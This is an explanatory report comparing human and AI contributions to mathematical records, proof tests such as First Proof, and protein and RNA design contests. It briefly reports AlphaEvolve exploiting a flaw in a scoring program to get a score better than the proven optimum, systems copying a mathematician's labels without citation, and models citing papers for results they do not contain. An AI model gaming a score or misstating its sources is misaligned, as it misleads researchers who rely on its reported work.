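Hyra's construction, like the 2007 recipe, describes numbers by their digits, in this case 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 in base 12. Sums of two of these digits leave every possible remainder on division by 12, but differences never leave a remainder of 6. Each extra digit multiplies the number of remainders that sums can reach by 12, but the number that differences can reach by only about 11.6. The full construction combines this set with a second one so that the sums can far outnumber the differences.

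AlphaEvolve probably struggled with θ partly because of the form in which it had to answer. It missed a similar construction on a third problem about sums and differences, where the best human example is again made of lists of numbers whose total is limited. That example gives about 1.27, while AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 in a few hours without hints. Gerbicz had the advantage of describing a set by a rule instead of listing its elements. By July 2026 an AI agent could do this too, after people changed the task to allow it.

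Lin and Li also report that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5 with human guidance, reached 1.2851. Codex with GPT-5.4 reached 1.1121, and Claude Fable 5 reached 1.1133. The guidance may well account for most of the difference, but Lin and Li give no result for GPT-5.5 without it.

### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

People had overtaken a DeepMind system in a similar way in 2022. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two 5×5 matrices takes 125 multiplications of individual entries. That October, DeepMind announced that AlphaTensor had found a method that needs only 96, two fewer than the previous record. The method works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

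Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Linz, had reduced the number of multiplications to 95. Their idea was to start from AlphaTensor's method and have a program make small changes that kept it correct until one multiplication became unnecessary. Anyone can check the new method mechanically by multiplying out the formulas and comparing them with the textbook result.

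Moosbauer and Michael Poole lowered the number to 93 early in 2025 by searching only among methods with a particular symmetry. Their method also works for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve matched 93 in May 2025 but did not improve on it, so people had been ahead of DeepMind's systems on this problem for more than two and a half years. AI systems have improved so much since then that the record may have fallen.

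### Reworking what a machine produced

In the AlphaEvolve trial, people sometimes did better than the system by simplifying its work. One of the 67 problems was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible in a d-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and lines wrap around at the edges. A set of grid points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

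In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction from complicated surfaces, which Google's reasoning system Deep Think had a hard time analysing. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added some randomness. The result was smaller than the best known sets, with at most about

p^d − ((d − 2)/log 2 + 1)·p^(d−1)·log p

points in any dimension d from 3 upwards. They describe AlphaEvolve's version as a jumping-off point for human intuition, and Tao wrote up the proof separately. AlphaEvolve thus supplied the first idea, and people supplied the better construction and the proof.

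Other improvements came from changing the method. One problem is to write N! (the product 1 × 2 × … × N) as a product of N numbers while making the smallest of them as large as possible. AlphaEvolve improved on the benchmark for 20 values of N. Other researchers then found the exact answers with integer programming, a standard technique for optimisation in whole numbers. AlphaEvolve had found the best possible answer in 10 of the 20 cases. For N = 460, the benchmark was 135, AlphaEvolve reached 138 and the exact answer is 141.

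In one case, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve to confirm what they thought was the exact range of values for which an inequality about polynomials holds. AlphaEvolve's examples indicated that the true range was slightly larger. The researchers studied the examples and realised that they had overlooked the effect of requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, and a mathematician named Tang proved both after the trial's results came out.

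The system in these cases produced constructions and seldom proofs. By 2026 AI models were writing complete proofs of major results, and people could still improve on some of them. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that the number can grow at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. Mathematicians checked and simplified the argument, and Will Sawin of Princeton made the result more precise by showing that δ can be 0.014, though the decisive idea was the model's.

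### Telling the machine where to look

People also improved AlphaEvolve's results by giving it advice. Mathematicians already knew how to build one kind of two-dimensional Nikodym set, on a grid with q points along each side, that leaves out about q^1.5 of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q·log q, which for q = 10,000 is roughly 92,000 points instead of a million. The researchers then told it that q^1.5 was possible, but not how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the known result.

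A hint about the method was less effective on another problem. The task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2, for every d. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 before its progress slowed. When the researchers suggested a multiplicative pattern, in which the signs at positions n and m usually determine the sign at n × m, it reached 380 in the same time, about a third of the maximum.

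The researchers found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user knew the subject. This suggests that experts were adding something, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Much of the experts' advice came from published work, which a system that can read the literature could find without them.

They also had to supply reliable scoring. In a problem about the fewest triangles a network can contain, AlphaEvolve got a score better than the proven optimum. The scoring program had joined points on a graph with straight lines, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points to exploit the resulting error. The researchers noticed because they knew the right answer, and they changed the scoring rule. On an open problem, they would have had no known optimum to check the score against.

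### The prime-gap record

In the summer of 2026, a person set a record on a much more famous problem and held it for three days. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are 2 apart. Mathematicians have not proved this, but in 2013 Yitang Zhang showed that infinitely many pairs are less than 70 million apart. James Maynard reduced the bound to 600, and the Polymath project, an online collaboration, reduced it to 246. Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*.

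The method starts from a pattern, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6. All three can be prime for large n, but n, n + 2 and n + 4 cannot, because one of them is always a multiple of 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if no prime rules it out in this way. If they prove that an admissible pattern with k members contains at least two primes for infinitely many n, the gap between those primes is at most the length of the pattern. The shortest admissible pattern with 50 members has length 246, and the shortest with 49 has length 240. Stadlmann's result was therefore the smallest improvement this method allows.

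To manage with fewer members, mathematicians need to know more about how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders when you divide by a given number. An older theorem covers all divisors up to a certain size. Newer estimates cover larger divisors, but only those without large prime factors. For this bound, the Polymath project had lost more from the restriction than it gained from the larger range. Stadlmann found a way to combine the two kinds of result.

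The last step was a calculation with polynomials in 49 variables, which took days and a lot of computer memory. Stadlmann used polynomials of degree up to 21, while Polymath had gone up to 27. She presented her bound of 240 as a proof of concept and wrote that the same method would probably give a better bound with more computing resources.

Her paper appeared on 31 August, according to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). On the morning of 3 September, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI system had built on her work and reached 212. A few hours later, OpenAI published a proof of 186 and credited it to GPT-6 Astra. These values correspond to patterns with 45 and 40 members. Kowal (2026), in *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*, also says that Stadlmann's record lasted three days. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came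 for it*, treats OpenAI's part as a controversy.

For the bound of 212, a person supplied the new idea and a machine took it further. It is less clear whether OpenAI's system also used Stadlmann's idea. theHigherGeometer (2026), in a post on a social network popular with mathematicians, described Stadlmann's work as AI-free. The post also mentions an earlier rumour that a big AI company was about to improve the bound, and suggests that this may have hurried her into publishing. If so, OpenAI may already have had a better result when her paper came out. The three days would then be only the time between the two publications, and Stadlmann may never have been ahead.

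新智元 contrasts the twelve years people took to lower the bound from 246 to 240 with the three days AI took to lower it from 240 to 186. The comparison makes people look slower than they were, since few can have worked on the bound the whole time. Axiom also started from an idea that had taken a person much longer than three days to develop.

### A human technique in OpenAI's proofs

People can also contribute to an AI result without taking part in it, through work they published earlier. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) contains an example from October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results. Roman Sauer had a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with a more flexible object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions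 deeply creative and was stunned by how far apart the problems were.

By the definition used here, these solutions can still count as AI alone, since Sauer made no choices while the system worked. OpenAI's system learned from Sauer's work and then worked without his help, the reverse of the Go case, in which Pelrine learned a plan from a machine and then played without its help.

### How many problems has AI resolved?

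Cases like Gerbicz's and Stadlmann's should be read alongside what AI systems were achieving at the time. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. As recently as mid-2025, the big news had been that AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

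The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November working with the company's internal Claude models. A total that combines such collaborations with problems AI solved alone can't show how many would have been solved without a person choosing the approach.

OpenAI's October release comes closer to measuring what AI can do alone. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results, a rate of about 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so people are no longer the only ones producing general proofs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*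 (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost every result from a single prompt. If that is right, people contributed little beyond choosing and stating the problems.

People still had to check the results. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, which guarantees that the proof is correct for the statement as written in Lean, but someone has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also complain that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders cannot easily tell what help the model had on the rest.

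There is no comparable figure for people, such as the share of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems that mathematicians solve without AI. These cases also can't show whether people's advantage is shrinking, because AI systems and the problems people gave them changed at the same time.

The length of a human lead is also a poor measure of how hard the human result was to beat. The prime-gap record lasted three days, but several companies wanted to solve that problem. The record for θ lasted at least eleven months, but few people outside the field have heard of the problem, and it is unclear how many strong AI systems anyone had tried on it. Tests such as First Proof avoid this difficulty by giving AI systems a set of research problems that is fixed in advance and whose solutions are unpublished.

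## Crowd projects and blind contests in protein and RNA science

Protein and RNA scientists check answers against laboratory measurements, as mathematicians check them with proofs. Measurements are less exact than proofs, but they allow blind contests, in which the organisers withhold the measurements until everyone has submitted a prediction.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Protein design means finding a sequence that will fold into a desired shape or stick to a chosen target. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10^130 possible sequences, according to the review *Protein engineering*. RNA is a chain of four kinds of smaller unit, called nucleotides, many of which pair up with each other. RNA design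 usually means finding a sequence that folds into a given pattern of pairs. To judge predictions, researchers determine the structure with X-rays or an electron microscope and measure how far each prediction is from it. To test a design, they make the molecule and check whether it folds or binds as intended.

### Foldit players against Rosetta

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used volunteers' home computers to run Rosetta, a program that searches for the protein shape with the lowest estimated energy. A screen saver showed the search in progress, and some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better themselves, as Baker recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker*. Those complaints led to the online game Foldit, in which players pull and twist a protein on the screen and can use some of Rosetta's routines. Their score is Rosetta's energy estimate, reversed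 so that lower energy earns more points.

In 2010 Seth Cooper and colleagues compared players with Rosetta on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The best player solution was clearly more accurate than Rosetta's for five proteins, about as accurate for three and less accurate for two. Players did well when a protein needed a large rearrangement that worsened the score before improving it. They did badly when they had to start from a fully stretched-out chain, so they needed a rough first shape from somewhere else.

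Rosetta was one of the leading automated methods of its day but far weaker than today's systems. Since AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, programs have predicted the structures of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure them. The early Foldit results are therefore weak evidence about what people could add to a strong AI system.

The players' best-known success came in 2011. For more than ten years, crystallographers had been unable to work out the structure of a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. They had X-ray data, but such data are incomplete, and one way to fill the gap is to start from a model that is already roughly right. A wide range of starting models had failed. Within three weeks, Foldit players produced one that worked. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski,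 Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011), whose authors included members of the Foldit team, described the enzyme's structure in detail.

In 2012 players redesigned an enzyme that joins two small molecules, adding 13 amino acids. After several rounds of design and laboratory testing, the best version was more than 18 times as active as the original. This improvement does not show whether the players did better than a program could have.

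By 2019 players were designing whole proteins from scratch, and they had produced more than ten million models, according to *Recent advances in de novo protein design*. Foldit's developers tested 146 of the top designs in the laboratory and found that 56 folded well. They also determined the structures of four, which closely matched the players' models. A success rate of 38% is impressive for amateurs, but here too the figures don't include results from a rival program, and the developers had chosen the 146 from millions.

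In a 2016 contest, Foldit players, students, trained crystallographers and automatic programs all built models from the same X-ray data, and a team of players produced the most accurate one. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* attributes part of the difference to software. In estimating energy, Foldit accounts for more physical forces than Coot, a standard program for building such models by hand, so the crystallographers might have done better with the players' tools.

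Players also wrote small programs, called recipes, that carry out a series of moves. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that in a later project with electron-microscope data, the winning players generally folded a protein by hand first and ran recipes towards the end. One popular recipe, Blue Fuse, resembled a method that Baker's group had developed independently but not yet published. Part of the players' contribution was therefore an algorithm, which a computer could run without them once it was written.

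Foldit players still contribute. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, from 2025, reports that they improved structures that experimenters had already published. In *Drugit*, players proposed several thousand small molecules that might bind to a protein of interest in drug design, and laboratory tests confirmed that one did. The project was a proof of concept and did not test the players against an AI system.

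### RNA puzzles

Eterna, which opened in 2011, is a similar game for RNA design. Players change one nucleotide at a time while a folding program predicts the resulting shape, and the project makes some of the designs in a laboratory. Rowles (2013) wrote in *Power to the people* that Eterna already seemed to be better at RNA design than trained researchers and complex algorithms.

A year later, Jeehyung Lee and colleagues published better evidence. In laboratory tests on about a dozen target shapes over the course of a year, the players' designs did significantly better than those of the existing algorithms. So did those of EteRNABot, a program the researchers built from the players' most successful rules. The players had discovered rules that the programmers had missed, such as which way round to place the strongest pairs where several arms of the molecule meet.

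The best-known comparison uses Eterna100, a set of 100 puzzles published in 2016. Players had solved all of them, while the best of six programs solved 54. A puzzle counts as solved when a folding program predicts that the proposed sequence will take the target shape, so the benchmark tests search, not laboratory success. Programs usually get five runs at each puzzle, as in *RNA design via structure-aware multifrontier ensemble optimization*, but a whole community of players could try as often as it liked. According to *DesiRNA*, the Eterna community had also helped choose the puzzles, using tests that showed where programs failed. As with the chess fortresses, the score exaggerates how often people would beat programs on a typical problem.

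Programs then caught up, at first with the players' help. *EternaBrain* (2019) trained a neural network on about 30,000 moves by 72 leading players and combined it with six strategies that players had compiled. The combined program solved 61 of the 100 puzzles. An earlier program, NEMO, written by the Eterna player Fernando Portela, had solved 95. In 2025 *DesiRNA* reported a program that solved all 100 within 24 hours using a general search method, without learning from players' moves, so the players' lead on these puzzles lasted nine years at most.

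Laboratory design is a harder test because the folding programs that guide it are imperfect. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (2025) describes RNA molecules that Eterna players designed to respond to several other RNAs at once. The closest recent test of players against a generative model was a blind Eterna contest on pseudoknots, structures in which a loop of the molecule pairs with a stretch outside it. The developers of the model, gRNAde, reported in 2025 that it had matched human experts.

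### The Quantum Moves retraction

Players of Quantum Moves, a physics game from Aarhus University in Denmark, also seemed to have beaten algorithms, but the result did not hold up. They used a simulated laser beam to move an atom, which behaves like water in a bowl, quickly and without leaving it sloshing. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015) explained why people might be good at this. A program that improves a path in small steps can get stuck, and one that makes random jumps can be extremely slow. A person might work methodically most of the time and occasionally make a leap.

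In 2016 the team reported in *Nature* that players had succeeded where purely numerical methods failed, and that algorithms built on the players' solutions beat the leading established algorithms. *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (Sels, 2017) tested a simple alternative that makes random local changes to a path and keeps those that help. It found very good solutions in a few thousand attempts, while the most successful optimisation method in the 2016 paper had needed 740 million.

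*Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019) confirmed that Sels's method did much better than every player and every algorithm derived from the players. It also showed that GRAPE, a standard algorithm for this kind of problem, found better solutions than the players did. GRAPE calculates how a small change at each moment would affect the result and adjusts the path accordingly. The team retracted the *Nature* paper in 2020.

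The players were good at the game. Sels suggests that this was because the limit on how fast the atom can travel is almost entirely classical, so everyday intuition about carrying a bowl of water works. The problem was the comparison, because a win over a program is only impressive if the program is good. Researchers who hope that people will win may not notice that their program is performing badly, so it helps to let people who want the program to win choose it and set it up.

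### Experts and servers in CASP16

Every two years, the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, send out the sequences of molecules whose structures are not yet public, and developers around the world enter their own methods. Automated servers have to answer without human help, whereas expert groups have more time, can use any software and can choose among the results by hand.

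Human experts no longer have an advantage in predicting the structures of single proteins. Yang-Server, an automated system, was the most accurate individual entrant in CASP16 in 2024. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods with human input had beaten servers for much of CASP's history. On another task, predicting how small drug-like molecules attach to proteins, the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it comfortably beat every participating group.

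Human experts still led in predicting RNA structure. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from 65 groups for 42 targets containing RNA or DNA. The top three groups, Vfold, GuangzhouRNA-human and KiharaLab, all consisted of human experts. Twelve groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server on single molecules, although one of them, Yang-Server, was itself a server.

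Vfold beat the AlphaFold 3 server by a modest margin. On 20 RNA targets with fewer than 400 nucleotides, Vfold averaged 0.566 and the server 0.501, according to *DRfold2 is a deep learning-based tool*. On this scale, 1 is a perfect match and about 0.45 means roughly the right overall fold. No group scored above 0.8 on a natural RNA whose structure was new. AlphaFold 3, the system the experts beat, is strong on proteins but mediocre on RNA.

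Some of the experts' advantage came from knowledge. AlphaFold 3 does not look up known structures of related RNA molecules, and its server ranked poorly on targets where such a structure existed. For some RNAs with few known relatives, the literature contained useful experimental information that a standard automated search missed. Two expert groups were also much better than the servers at predicting T-loops, a common structural feature of RNA. The role of knowledge was even clearer in the previous round, CASP15, where four targets were artificial RNAs and some experts worked out from the sequences what the designers had been trying to build.

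But the leading groups had also generated many candidate structures with AlphaFold 3 and other programs and picked the best by hand. Suppose a program gets a certain target right in 2% of its runs. One run will probably fail, but 100 runs have an 87% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). Someone still has to recognise the right answer, so an expert group that submits it may have contributed judgement, but much of the group's advantage over a single run comes from computing time.

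Sampling can matter a lot in predicting protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates. The AlphaFold 3 server was about as good as the best methods when judged on each entrant's first choice, but slightly behind when judged on the best of five submissions, so part of the other groups' lead came from submitting a better range of guesses.

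One group gave the other participants about 8,040 candidate models for each of many targets. Some of the less successful groups improved, but overall the predictions did not get closer to the experimental results. The leading groups may already have had enough candidates, or may have been unable to tell which were best.

People also made choices before the sampling began. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes how groups that did well on complexes adjusted the sets of related sequences they gave AlphaFold, and sometimes gave it only part of a protein. One group had notable success with complexes of antibodies and their targets, which were particularly difficult, by combining an older physics-based method with heavy sampling from several versions of AlphaFold, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much the older method contributed.

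The fairest comparison for an expert group would be an automated system with the same tools and as many candidates. A 2025 contest on the data-science site Kaggle came close for RNA. Entrants submitted code that had to predict unseen structures without human intervention. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* reports that the top three entries matched Vfold within statistical error. The best entry used no deep learning and relied on finding known structures of related molecules, which automated a task that experts already did better than AlphaFold 3.

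Servers had been improving in CASP too. Before CASP16, their RNA predictions were on average less accurate than the best related structure already in the public database, but in CASP16 they were slightly more accurate. Predictions for CASP17 closed on 11 September 2026, and CASP (2026) scheduled the results for release around the opening of its conference on 30 November. CASP16, held in 2024, is still the latest round with a full published analysis. Its assessors' papers appeared in the year after its conference.

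### Binder-design competitions

Adaptyv Bio, a company in Lausanne, also runs open competitions in protein design. Entrants design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. The company's laboratory makes the designs and measures how they respond to the target at several concentrations. The main result is the dissociation constant, the target concentration at which half of the binder molecules are bound. A lower value means tighter binding.

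Entrants in Adaptyv's 2024 competition designed proteins to bind EGFR, a protein involved in cancer. They submitted more than 1,800 designs, and Adaptyv tested 601. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* gives the best dissociation constants as 1.21 nanomolar for improved versions of existing binders and 82 nanomolar for designs made from scratch. The company Cradle won the second round with a design that started from the antibody drug cetuximab. Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* reports that only two of the 400 designs tested in that round bound more tightly than cetuximab.

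A person made the good decision to improve a proven drug instead of starting from nothing. The rest needed little human work. In *Optimizing Cetuximab*, Constance describes the design step as one click on Cradle's platform.

Teams with similar tools can get very different results. In *Bits to Binders*, 28 teams designed 12,000 proteins to help immune cells recognise a marker on cancer cells. Eighteen teams used the same program to generate shapes, and 12 broadly followed the same standard series of programs. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 707 designs worked, about 6%, but teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

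That range suggests that human choices mattered a great deal, although luck probably widened it. About a fifth of the sequences were nearly identical to another from the same team, so one good idea could produce many successes. Kosonocky and colleagues found measurable features of the successful designs, and filtering by them would have nearly doubled the success rate. They worked out the filter after seeing the results, so it may do less well on a new target. It could still automate some of the better teams' judgement.

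AI agents also competed in a later hackathon to design binders for TREM2, a protein on immune cells. Of the 65 designs from human teams, 25 bound (38%), compared with 12 of 35 from autonomous agents (34%), according to Note's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context*. A difference that small could easily be chance.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a much larger test, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), in which two Claude models designed binders for 16 targets. Six of the targets had featured in Adaptyv competitions or hackathons. Claude chose where on each target to bind, which open-source programs to run and which designs to submit. The contest figures below include only binders designed from scratch, so they leave out entries like Cradle's.

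| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv says Claude surpassed the hit rates of all of Adaptyv's competitions, but the differences for EGFR and 15-PGDH are not statistically significant. Claude's tightest binder was at least as good as the best contest entry designed from scratch on five of the six targets. Most of these comparisons are between separate experiments, but for RBX1 the laboratory retested the winning contest entry alongside Claude's designs. Claude's best design bound at 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the winning entry.

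Claude had some human help before it started. Its instructions were about 16,000 words long, and roughly a third of that was scientific guidance on how an expert runs such a project. Its reading list included reports or results from four of the six contests. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a comparable project with human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat them.

The contest averages are also a weak baseline, this time in the AI system's favour, because they combine experts with beginners and good tools with bad ones. In the Nipah contest, 8 of 9 designs made with the program Mosaic bound, compared with about 1% of those made with another program, BoltzGen. Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies* adds that Mosaic requires more hands-on coding. Claude's instructions mentioned Mosaic, but Claude submitted no designs made with it. An expert who knew how to use Mosaic might therefore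 have done much better than Claude's 21%, though nine designs are too few to estimate how much better.

Nipah was also the one target on which the best contest binders were tighter than Claude's. Protein G has a head, which attaches to human cells, and a stalk. Claude aimed at the head, while the tightest contest entries reportedly bound the stalk. Choosing the stalk may not have required human insight. Wuennemann and Miller, who entered the contest, ran an automatic program that predicts binding sites, and it flagged both the stalk and the head. An agent told to try every site that such a program flags might have found the tighter binders too.

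## Head-to-head tests in mathematics, programming and research

Most of the binder-design figures compare results from separate experiments. A head-to-head test instead gives people and AI systems the same tasks under rules that the organisers fix beforehand. The most careful of these tests are in mathematics, although the people in them had finished their work before the test began.

### First Proof's trial round

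In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved themselves but not yet published. The first ten problems appeared online on 5 February 2026. They were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove larger ones. Anyone could spend a week trying to solve them with any AI system.

When the organisers tested public models, they got a confident proof of each of the ten lemmas, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. Companies did better with unreleased systems. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, counts five apparently correct proofs from OpenAI and six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, one of them disputed. Together, the two companies' systems solved about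 eight of the ten lemmas, at least partially.

It is unclear how much of this the AI systems did alone. OpenAI's models received feedback from human experts, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people chose the best of a few attempts on some problems. Google said that nobody had intervened in its system's work, but the organisers could not check this. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the problems, had warned against treating them as a benchmark, partly because there were so few.

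### Ten problems, four systems and 24 hours

The organisers ran the second round themselves, from 28 May to 1 June 2026. Under the rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems, with no human help and no limit on computing. Thirty specialists then graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them.

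A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct proof could not fail solely because of bad writing or missing citations.

Three of the four entries were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have models check each other's work. The best was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed six problems. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles passed five, as did ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness. Princeton's Momus, which had technical faults, passed one. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed it too.

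ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186 and ChatGPT's cost $117, so the extra pass was expensive. The test also had only ten problems, so a system that would pass 60% of such problems in the long run could easily pass four or eight of them.

Between them, the systems passed seven problems. The times below come from the people who supplied the problems.

| Problem | Field | Time people needed | Systems that passed |
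|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for an earlier version | 3 |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Not given | 1 |
| 4 | Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
| 5 | Random differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 |
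| 8 | Matroids | Not given | 0 |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Not given | 3 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks (estimate for a strong graduate student) | 0 |

The time people spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked seriously for four or five months to solve problem 6, but two systems solved it essentially flawlessly within a day. Larry Guth's proof for problem 4 took the equivalent of a few full working days, but every system failed to solve that problem.

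Published work helps to explain the difference. Richard Schwartz had spent years on the conjecture behind problem 2, but his proof was in print, and three systems adapted it to the new version. Some of them copied his terminology and labels without citing him. The systems could also find new arguments, as ProofCouncil did on problem 5, where its solution differed from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

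### The three problems that no system solved

Problem 4 concerns a map from one four-dimensional box onto another that does not enlarge any two-dimensional area. The task is to prove that if the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's, either the product of the first box's two longest sides or its volume must be larger to make up for it. Guth's new idea was to remove a rectangle from the second box, remove from the first everything that the map sends to that rectangle, and study what remains. The remaining spaces have extra topological structure, which constrains the map.

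ProofCouncil found some of Guth's ideas but not this one. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, and its answer stated explicitly that it had not proved the inequality. ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain and that was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove.

The systems came closer on problem 10, which was to prove that certain algebras built from a graph have a property called proper proximality. The human solution extends an existing argument from groups to algebras, where many of the original steps fail. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT had workable strategies but did not prove the technical steps. One referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's version.

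Problem 8 is about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors. The task is to determine whether a certain symmetry of a matroid extends to a larger space of geometric objects. The human solution shows that it does by constructing the extension and verifying that it always produces an object of the right kind. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set the problem, had given a good AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it. ProofCouncil's submission failed at a step like the one they had worried about. It wrongly attributed a crucial fact to the literature, though the referees thought the fact was probably true. UCLA's submission made real progress but had major gaps in two lemmas.

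Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team drew a similar distinction in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). On some of the unsolved problems, the systems lacked one unexpected idea, while on others they had the right outline but could not work out all the details. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, thought the three problems were further from anything in the literature than the rest, but not necessarily harder.

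### Newer models on the same problems

By September 2026, a newer system had produced proofs for all three. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the system, UCLA's Ansatz, on the June problems and reported the results in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Ten copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked in parallel and stored partial results in a shared memory for later sessions to build on. A fresh session of the same model checked each result before the others could rely on it. Ansatz solved problems 8 and 10 in its first run, which was limited to about six and a half hours per problem.

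Ansatz needed a second run, with no time limit, to solve Problem 4. Before it succeeded, an operator also forced it to consult a model about its overall approach, so the result is not quite the work of AI alone. Guth's proof had been public for three months, and although Ansatz could not search the web, the people running it could have read the proof.

The larger reservation is that a model judged these proofs, whereas specialists judged the June ones. Jiang and colleagues show that model review can miss errors. In a version of Ansatz without the separate checker, the models working on the problems reviewed their own results and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh checker then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, and one of the seven problems this version had apparently solved turned out to be unsolved. The full system had a separate checker, so its proofs are probably more reliable,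 but referees could still find gaps.

More searching did not always help. Ansatz used 322 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on problem 3 and accumulated 4,102 intermediate results, but produced only a partial answer. It solved problem 4 with 281 million tokens and 586 intermediate results.

### The October round

First Proof's third round used ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that each system again had 24 hours and no human input, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. So the test no longer included a problem that people had solved and every AI system had missed.

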